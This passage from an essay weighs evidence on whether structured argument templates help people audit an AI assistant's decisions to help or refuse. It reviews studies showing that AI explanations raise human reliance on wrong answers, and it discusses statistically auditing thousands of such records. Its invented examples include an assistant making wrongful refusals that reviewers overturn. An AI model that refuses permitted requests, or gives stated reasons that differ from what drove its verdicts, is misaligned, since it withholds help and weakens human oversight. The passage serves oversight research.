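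Neither comparison can settle the question. Changes in equipment, training or inspection could explain a fall in accidents over time. A high accident rate offshore could mean only that drilling at sea is dangerous and that regulators require safety cases in the most dangerous industries. Leveson herself warns against comparing countries this way, noting that Britain's good workplace safety record began long before it used safety cases.

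Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, although they work in the York research group that helped develop the method. The most thorough earlier review they found relied on published papers and interviews, and few of those papers contained systematic data. They found many engineers who think safety cases are useful, but no controlled study showing that safety cases do at least as much good as other uses of the money. They also find the objection about confirmation bias credible.

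Such a study would be very hard to run because few companies would build the same aircraft twice to compare two ways of checking it, and serious accidents are so rare that even a large benefit might take decades to appear. Smaller experiments can examine parts of the process. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) tested whether the choice of notation changes the structure of the arguments people write. But a better-structured argument helps an auditor only if it also makes errors easier to find.

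Habli and colleagues raise the possibility that safety cases work partly because writing them makes engineers understand their system better. Researchers often treat this manual work as a burden and try to automate it. If that understanding is the main benefit, nobody gains it when a model fills in a template by itself, and the reviewer gets only the document.

### Experiments on structured judgment

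Psychologists can test structured methods more directly on problems with known answers. One such method is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which intelligence agencies teach to counter confirmation bias. An analyst lists every plausible explanation and the evidence, then marks in a table how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

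In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or work in their own way. The analysts who had learned the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, similarly found that analysts who used the method were better at judging the usefulness of information but slightly less accurate overall than those who did not. A statistical correction helped far more than the method did. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

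These experiments used artificial problems and recently trained analysts, so experienced users might do better on real cases. The results still count against assuming that a table of evidence and alternatives necessarily improves a judgment. People also skipped steps, and reviewers could likewise skip parts of a template, even if software requires a model to fill in every field.

Results for argument mapping are more encouraging. Mapping an argument means drawing its claims as boxes and connecting them to the reasons for and against. In *Improving Analytical Reasoning and Argument Understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied university students who practised this in a twelve-week seminar. The students improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. If both groups had started level, an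 average seminar student would have finished ahead of about three quarters of the comparison group.

The students were not randomly assigned to the seminar, so some of the gain may reflect who chose to take it. More importantly for templates, they drew the maps themselves and got months of practice. The study therefore supports teaching reviewers to map arguments, but it doesn't show that a reviewer who receives a finished map from a model will find the mistake in it.

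### Explanations can make wrong answers more convincing

Studies of people who work with AI come closer to testing an audit. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people solve problems with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the system's recommendations made people more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong, and did not improve the joint results.

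Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In an experiment with 308 people, adding an explanation made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the response gave sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies.

A simple calculation shows why an evaluator should count the two kinds of answer separately. Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts of "help" or "refuse", of which 80 are right. Reviewers can accept each verdict or reverse it:

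| What reviewers see | Right verdicts accepted, out of 80 | Wrong verdicts reversed, out of 20 | Right after review, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Verdict and argument | 76 | 5 | 81 |

In this invented example, showing reviewers the argument improves the final results because they stop reversing good verdicts, but it also halves the number of errors they catch. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the reviewers had become better auditors, when they had mainly become more likely to agree with a model that is usually right.

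Showing people arguments for and against a claim may help them find errors. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), 80 people checked factual claims. People who read a model's explanation were about as accurate as people who used a search engine, and faster, but they trusted the explanation too much when it was wrong. Showing people explanations of both why the claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance, but did not make them significantly more accurate than people who used the search engine.

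That result supports using templates with critical questions, which require the model to write something against its own verdict. The findings on sources support including a provenance field. However, the explanations in these experiments were not completed argument templates, and participants could look up the answers to most of the questions. A reviewer of the daughter's case has no independent source on whether she may open the box. An entry that reads "her message, which nobody checked" would at least make that clear.

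### What experts made of GroundWork

GroundWork, a system that Vink and colleagues presented in November 2026, extracts claims, evidence, warrants and rebuttals from a set of documents and links each one to its source passage. Reviewers can then rearrange the argument, add to it, or temporarily remove evidence to see how much depends on it. A language model can propose changes, but they take effect only when a person accepts them.

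In a demonstration the researchers wrote themselves, a scientist asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. GroundWork finds sixteen pieces of evidence in favour and four against. Colouring the evidence by source shows that twelve of the sixteen come from four studies in mice. In the one large clinical trial, tumours responded in 27.7% of patients who received the drug with an existing treatment, compared with 36.0% of those who received the existing treatment alone. The case for the drug depends on an unstated warrant, that results in mice carry over to people, so the scientist narrows the claim.

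The example shows how a structured record could expose an error that a simple count of evidence would hide, but not how often real users would notice it. The only user study involved four experts, in consulting, product development, law and immunology, who each had a guided session of about an hour. Vink and colleagues did not compare GroundWork with an ordinary document or chat, and did not measure whether the experts found errors.

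The interviews suggest that an audit record should include each source's date and authority, as well as whether it counts for or against a claim. The lawyer said that a ruling from a higher court can outweigh a larger number of lower-court rulings, and the consultant worried about combining a text from 2026 with a diagram from 2019. In a safety judgment, a current policy and a three-year-old one might support the same premise but deserve different weight.

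The consultant also described learning to understand documents by working through them, and feared losing control if software took over. This matches what Habli and colleagues suspect about safety cases. A developer could test the idea by having reviewers write down their main reason for or against helping before they see the model's record. That would take longer, but it would show whether reviewers found anything missing from the record.

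### Thousands of records at once

An assistant makes far more safety judgments than people can read, so most records will never have a human reviewer. The records may be most useful for statistical analysis. With 10,000 of them, an auditor can look for mistakes that the model keeps making, rather than only checking whether one refusal was right. Uniform fields make such patterns easier to count.

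Suppose 2% of 10,000 verdicts are wrong and an auditor has time to read 200 records. A random sample would contain about four errors. Now suppose the auditor uses the fields to find 500 records in which the model assumed the writer was allowed to open something, although the message mentions that someone else keeps the key. If a fifth of those verdicts are wrong, reading 200 of the records would reveal about 40 errors. The auditor would still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, because verdicts in the selected records are wrong much more often than average.

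Auditors can also find small biases by comparing many records. Suppose the assistant helps 80% of carers who write fluent English and 75% of those who don't. An auditor couldn't see this difference in any single record, and would need about 1,100 comparable messages of each kind to have a good chance of detecting it. The template has no field for the quality of the writing, so the auditor must also keep the original messages or have software classify them before deleting them. Many of the messages contain medical details about other people, so storing them puts those people's privacy at risk.

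The extra fields in Chang and Chang's format are more useful here. With the policy version in every record, a developer can check whether refusals rose after a rule changed. If the records also include reviewers' decisions, the developer can see which premises are rejected most often. For example, reviewers might overturn 30% of refusals that rest on "only her own account supports this" but 3% of those that cite a warning sign in the message. That would be a reason to reconsider the rule about unsupported claims, even though each refusal followed from its record.

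These counts cover only the stated reasons, which may not be what influenced the verdicts, so an auditor should also compare the verdicts with the messages. An auditor who searches many fields will also find patterns that arose by chance. Among 100 comparisons with no real difference, about five will look significant at the usual 5% level, so the auditor should check any pattern on new records.

A developer could get some of these benefits without a template by having another model sort free-form answers into categories. But that model could not recover an assumption that the assistant never wrote down. A template collects the same information every time, including what the assistant assumed and what it left unanswered, and an auditor can use that information to choose which of the 10,000 cases to investigate.
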